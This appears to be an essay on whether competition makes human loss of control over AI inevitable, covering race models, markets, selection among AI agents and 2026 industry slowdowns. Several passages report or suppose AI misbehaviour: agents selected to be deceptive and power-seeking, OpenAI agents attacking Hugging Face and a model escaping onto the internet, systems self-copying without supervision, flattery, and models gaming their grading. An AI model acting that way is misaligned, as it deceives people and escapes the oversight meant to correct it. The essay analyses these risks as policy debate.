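A large lead can make restraint harder. Suppose one state would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both paused, and losing control is three times as bad as victory is good. The leader then does best to pause, but the other state does best to race, because racing offers its only real chance of winning.

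In practice, the outcome depends on how dangerous governments believe AI to be. Two governments that read the same evidence differently could race even if one of them was terrified. The 15 per cent risk is an assumption, and Roussel and colleagues expect adding states would make a pause harder to sustain. (Two of them also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) On the other hand, the model may leave out some of the harms of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

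People seem to respond to their rivals more than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 participants race in pairs. In each round, a safe move took a player one step forward, and an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more. But unsafe moves raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players often chose the unsafe move, and did so no less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They chose it more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

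The researchers looked for those last two patterns after their original predictions failed, so other experiments should test them. The patterns are still relevant to whether the outcome is inevitable, because they suggest that caution can spread between competitors, as recklessness can.

### Who is in charge of a market?

Marx thought that competition controls capitalists as well as workers. He wrote in *Capital* that it imposes "external coercive laws" on every individual capitalist, so an employer's good intentions make little difference. In one of his examples, 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, wrote to the government in 1863 about child labour. They deplored it, but said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent it, and asked for a law.

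Parliament extended the factory laws to potteries the following year. Marx's example therefore shows how competition can trap decent employers and how they can escape. The potters had the advantage of a single parliament that could bind them all at once.

Later writers have treated the market almost as a machine with its own purposes. The most extreme is the English philosopher Nick Land, whose essay *Machinic Desire* (1993) described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of its enemy's resources. Most people who think this way are alarmed, but Land welcomes the invasion and regards human attempts at control as the obstacle. His image reflects how profit from today's technology pays for tomorrow's. However, it is a poor argument for inevitability because it gives no reason why a factory law or a tax would fail.

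Dominic Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* offers more of a mechanism. He argues that the corporate market may already be a superintelligence, because it coordinates more activity than any person could plan and pursues a single goal, the return on capital. Limited liability lets shareholders ignore most of the harm their companies do, managers who put other aims first risk their jobs, and the most ruthless companies attract the most money. In his view, such a market values human life only where profit requires it. Wright's distinction between exploitation and exclusion raises the same worry about a class rather than a system.

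Leggett overstates how strongly the market forces companies to pursue only profit. Courts in many countries give managers wide freedom to decide what is good for a company, and some companies write purposes other than profit into their founding documents. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. Leggett accepts that states protect human welfare to some extent, but thinks companies can use money to get around those protections. They sometimes do, though Britain's factory laws and many later laws survived determined opposition from business.

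The philosopher Chiara Cordelli, in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, agrees that nobody controls the system but avoids treating it as an agent. Investors shape a society's future by deciding which industries grow, but they don't choose that future together. An investor who ignores returns loses out to others, so investors are also subject to "the whim of market competition". Cordelli calls this the rule of none. She thinks the wrong is alienation, because citizens cannot see their society as something they have made together. Many critics would call it domination, but she argues that domination requires somebody's will and that nobody's will directs the system.

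Cordelli supports this with a thought experiment in which a trustworthy and transparent computer makes all the important decisions about a person's life, and does so for good reasons. She thinks something would still be wrong, because the person would no longer be the author of that life. If she is right, handing over control would be a loss even if the machines looked after everyone well.

On her account, people have already lost much of their control over the future to the market, which complicates the story that they have control now and might lose it to machines. She doesn't regard this loss as inevitable, and proposes public banks and democratic planning of investment. Since a single country that planned its investments would still have to compete with others, she adds international controls on the movement of capital, which may be harder to arrange than her other proposals.

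### Do ruthless machines spread fastest?

Competition could also act on the machines. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that natural selection needs only variation, the copying of traits, and variants that spread at different rates, so it can act on things that aren't alive. He compares an AI agent instructed "don't break the law" with one instructed "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so it will usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. After enough rounds of copying, the most common agents might be deceptive and power-seeking, even though nobody wanted them to be.

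Software could go through those rounds quickly. Suppose the unscrupulous kind starts as 1 per cent of all agents and spreads 2 per cent faster than the rest in each generation. It would make up half of all agents after about 230 generations. That is nearly 6,000 years for humans, but less than five years for software that companies replace every week.

Boudry and Friederich reply that the result depends on who controls reproduction. Dog breeding meets all of Hendrycks's conditions, yet it has produced gentle, obedient animals because breeders stop aggressive dogs from having puppies. AI development resembles domestication. People decided which systems to build, copy and withdraw; GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. In the example above, the unscrupulous agents would lose their advantage if regulators and customers removed slightly more than 2 per cent of them in each generation.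 As in Mohseni's model of selection, a lot depends on whether anyone can recognise these agents.

But domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred dogs to fight, and that an army could do the same with AI. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", that is, copied themselves without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios but are more worried. They object that farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't help an animal escape, while companies select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs now play far better than any person and are no harder to control. This is a weak reply, because a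 chess program can only play chess, while an AI agent with internet access can do many things its makers never intended.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test. OpenAI had complete control over which agents to train and copy, and the agents still attacked another company. Because OpenAI did the selecting, Boudry and Friederich could fairly say that natural selection wasn't to blame. But their reply to Hendrycks is then less reassuring than it looks, because training can produce dangerous behaviour even when developers control the selection.

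Domestication might also harm people even when it gives them what they select for. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI is selected for usefulness, which makes it submissive and flattering instead of domineering. On this view, the danger is that AI reinforces people's unrealistic beliefs, as Claude did in some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that each failed attempt to wipe out such systems would favour the ones that are hardest to remove. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological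 Research. Such control would be difficult when anyone can download and copy a model.

### When technology leaves people little choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Historians mostly use the term as a criticism, since they can usually find people who chose how to use an invention. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that both sides can be right at different scales. A town or a company may have considerable freedom, but over centuries, societies that reject a powerful technology tend to lose wars or markets to rivals that adopt it. Dafoe therefore expects determinism to hold best where military and economic competition is strong.

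In Japan, for example, restraint in making guns depended on the absence of a serious rival. The Tokugawa rulers restricted gun making for more than two centuries, during a long peace in which few foreigners could enter the country. After American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded trade, Japanese leaders rushed to buy and build modern weapons.

The United States and China are serious rivals, so Dafoe's condition largely holds for AI. Their rivalry is good evidence that both will adopt AI that makes them stronger, but weaker evidence that they will give up the ability to check or overrule it, because a state gains nothing from an army of machines it cannot direct. Competition forces people to hand over control only where the delay caused by human supervision would hurt them more than the mistakes it prevents.

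Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume society is more passive than it is. He says that in their account every feedback makes the problem worse and nobody resists enough to change the outcome. He expects people who lose their work to organise against AI, and people who live off the AI industry to defend it. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds. Fear of a powerful future AI could lead to laws or unrest that change its development before it exists. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity".

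His historical examples give mixed support. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the threshing machines did not return on the same scale, and judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Labour was cheap and plentiful in the countryside, so farmers lost little by giving up the machines. The riots succeeded where competition was weak, as Dafoe's theory would predict.

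Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will win. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before an upheaval. His criticism is better taken as a reason to doubt that disempowerment will be smooth than as a reason to doubt that it will happen, particularly if workers resist only once nobody needs their labour.

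### Does slow adoption keep people in control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against inevitability in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electric motors brought large gains to factories only after owners had rearranged whole buildings and retrained workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similarly slow pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI.

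They doubt that competition generally rewards carelessness, and the history of self-driving cars supports their view. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving business two years later. Cruise lost its permit to operate without drivers in California in 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured woman, and its owner later stopped funding the service. Waymo, which moved more cautiously, continued to expand. Regulators and the public penalized recklessness, as the fine does for the trading firms.

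The argument is stronger for some organisations than for others. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and the labour market is nowhere near collapse. But AI companies have adopted AI very quickly. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. A software company can change its methods in weeks and needs no permission from patients or city officials. Slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against what happens inside such a company.

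Even slow adoption can become widespread. Factories took decades to adopt electricity, but almost all of them eventually did. A slow pace gives people time to write rules and keep their skills, but it only helps if they use that time.

### Weapons and babies that nobody makes

People have sometimes refused a technology altogether. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and most countries have since joined a 1972 treaty banning such weapons. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, many countries banned human cloning, and there is still no credible report of a cloned baby. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no race to copy him followed.

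These cases disprove the claim that people always build whatever they can, but people lost little by giving up these technologies. Germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own soldiers, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons. Cloning a baby would be dangerous and bring almost no military or economic benefit. In the game between states, the winner's advantage was small. The advantage from AI could be enormous, and companies earn money from each improvement.

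The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. The treaty's lack of inspections helped hide it. Training the most capable AI requires large data centres full of scarce chips, so inspectors could find it more easily than a laboratory that grows bacteria. They would have more trouble detecting the use of a finished model, or a ministry that had quietly stopped checking its software.

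A closer precedent may be the pause biologists called in 1974 on certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers complied, met at Asilomar in California the next year, and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work resumed. They only had to wait until they could handle a valuable technology, not give it up for ever. They were also a small community, with little commercial money at stake.

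States have shown some restraint about ceding control as well. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspections, but each side has its own reason to keep it, since neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

### Slowing down in 2026

AI companies began to call for restraint themselves in 2026. On 28 July more than 1,100 of their employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, citing faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate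 with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were less united.

Some companies also paused or delayed training. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them got onto the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic revealed in November that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research to make later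 models more capable.

On 29 September the companies' voluntary promises became part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to go further and pass a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI.

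These events count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which any company that slows down can no longer compete. Anthropic gave up six weeks in an industry where, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it risked almost half of that lead. OpenAI stopped work on its best models for eleven days and remained one of the leaders.

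These cases are much weaker evidence that companies could hold back for long. OpenAI paused both times after its own safeguards failed, and it decided when to start again. Karpf says Anthropic was ahead when it called for a slower pace. Both the experiment and the game between states suggest that restraint is easier for whoever is ahead, so a company that held back while it was losing would be better evidence. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but no company has delayed its work for anything close to that long.

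He still regards a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. The race argument therefore also applies to states, where the 2026 measures are weakest. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could build some of the trust that a mutual pause would require, but neither government can yet check what the other is training.

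The companies are in much the same position as the Staffordshire potters, who wanted a law because they couldn't trust one another to hold back. Critics suspect their motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf wants regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself. Both have a point, since the leading company in any industry can benefit from rules that slow its rivals. But a rule can serve Anthropic's interests and still change the incentives for everyone, as long as someone other than the companies enforces it.

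There may be little time to pass a law. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading researcher, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores, and that they learn to game the grading instead of helping people. The incidents of 2026 make this mechanism plausible, but they don't establish the three-year timeline, which is a forecast. If he is right, remedies that take decades, such as the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, would come too late.

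Even a successful slowdown at the leading AI companies would leave most other competition unchanged. Using existing models, a hospital could still cut its radiologists to save money, and a trading firm could drop human approval to beat its rival. Keeping people in charge there would require separate rules from the regulators of hospitals and trading firms.
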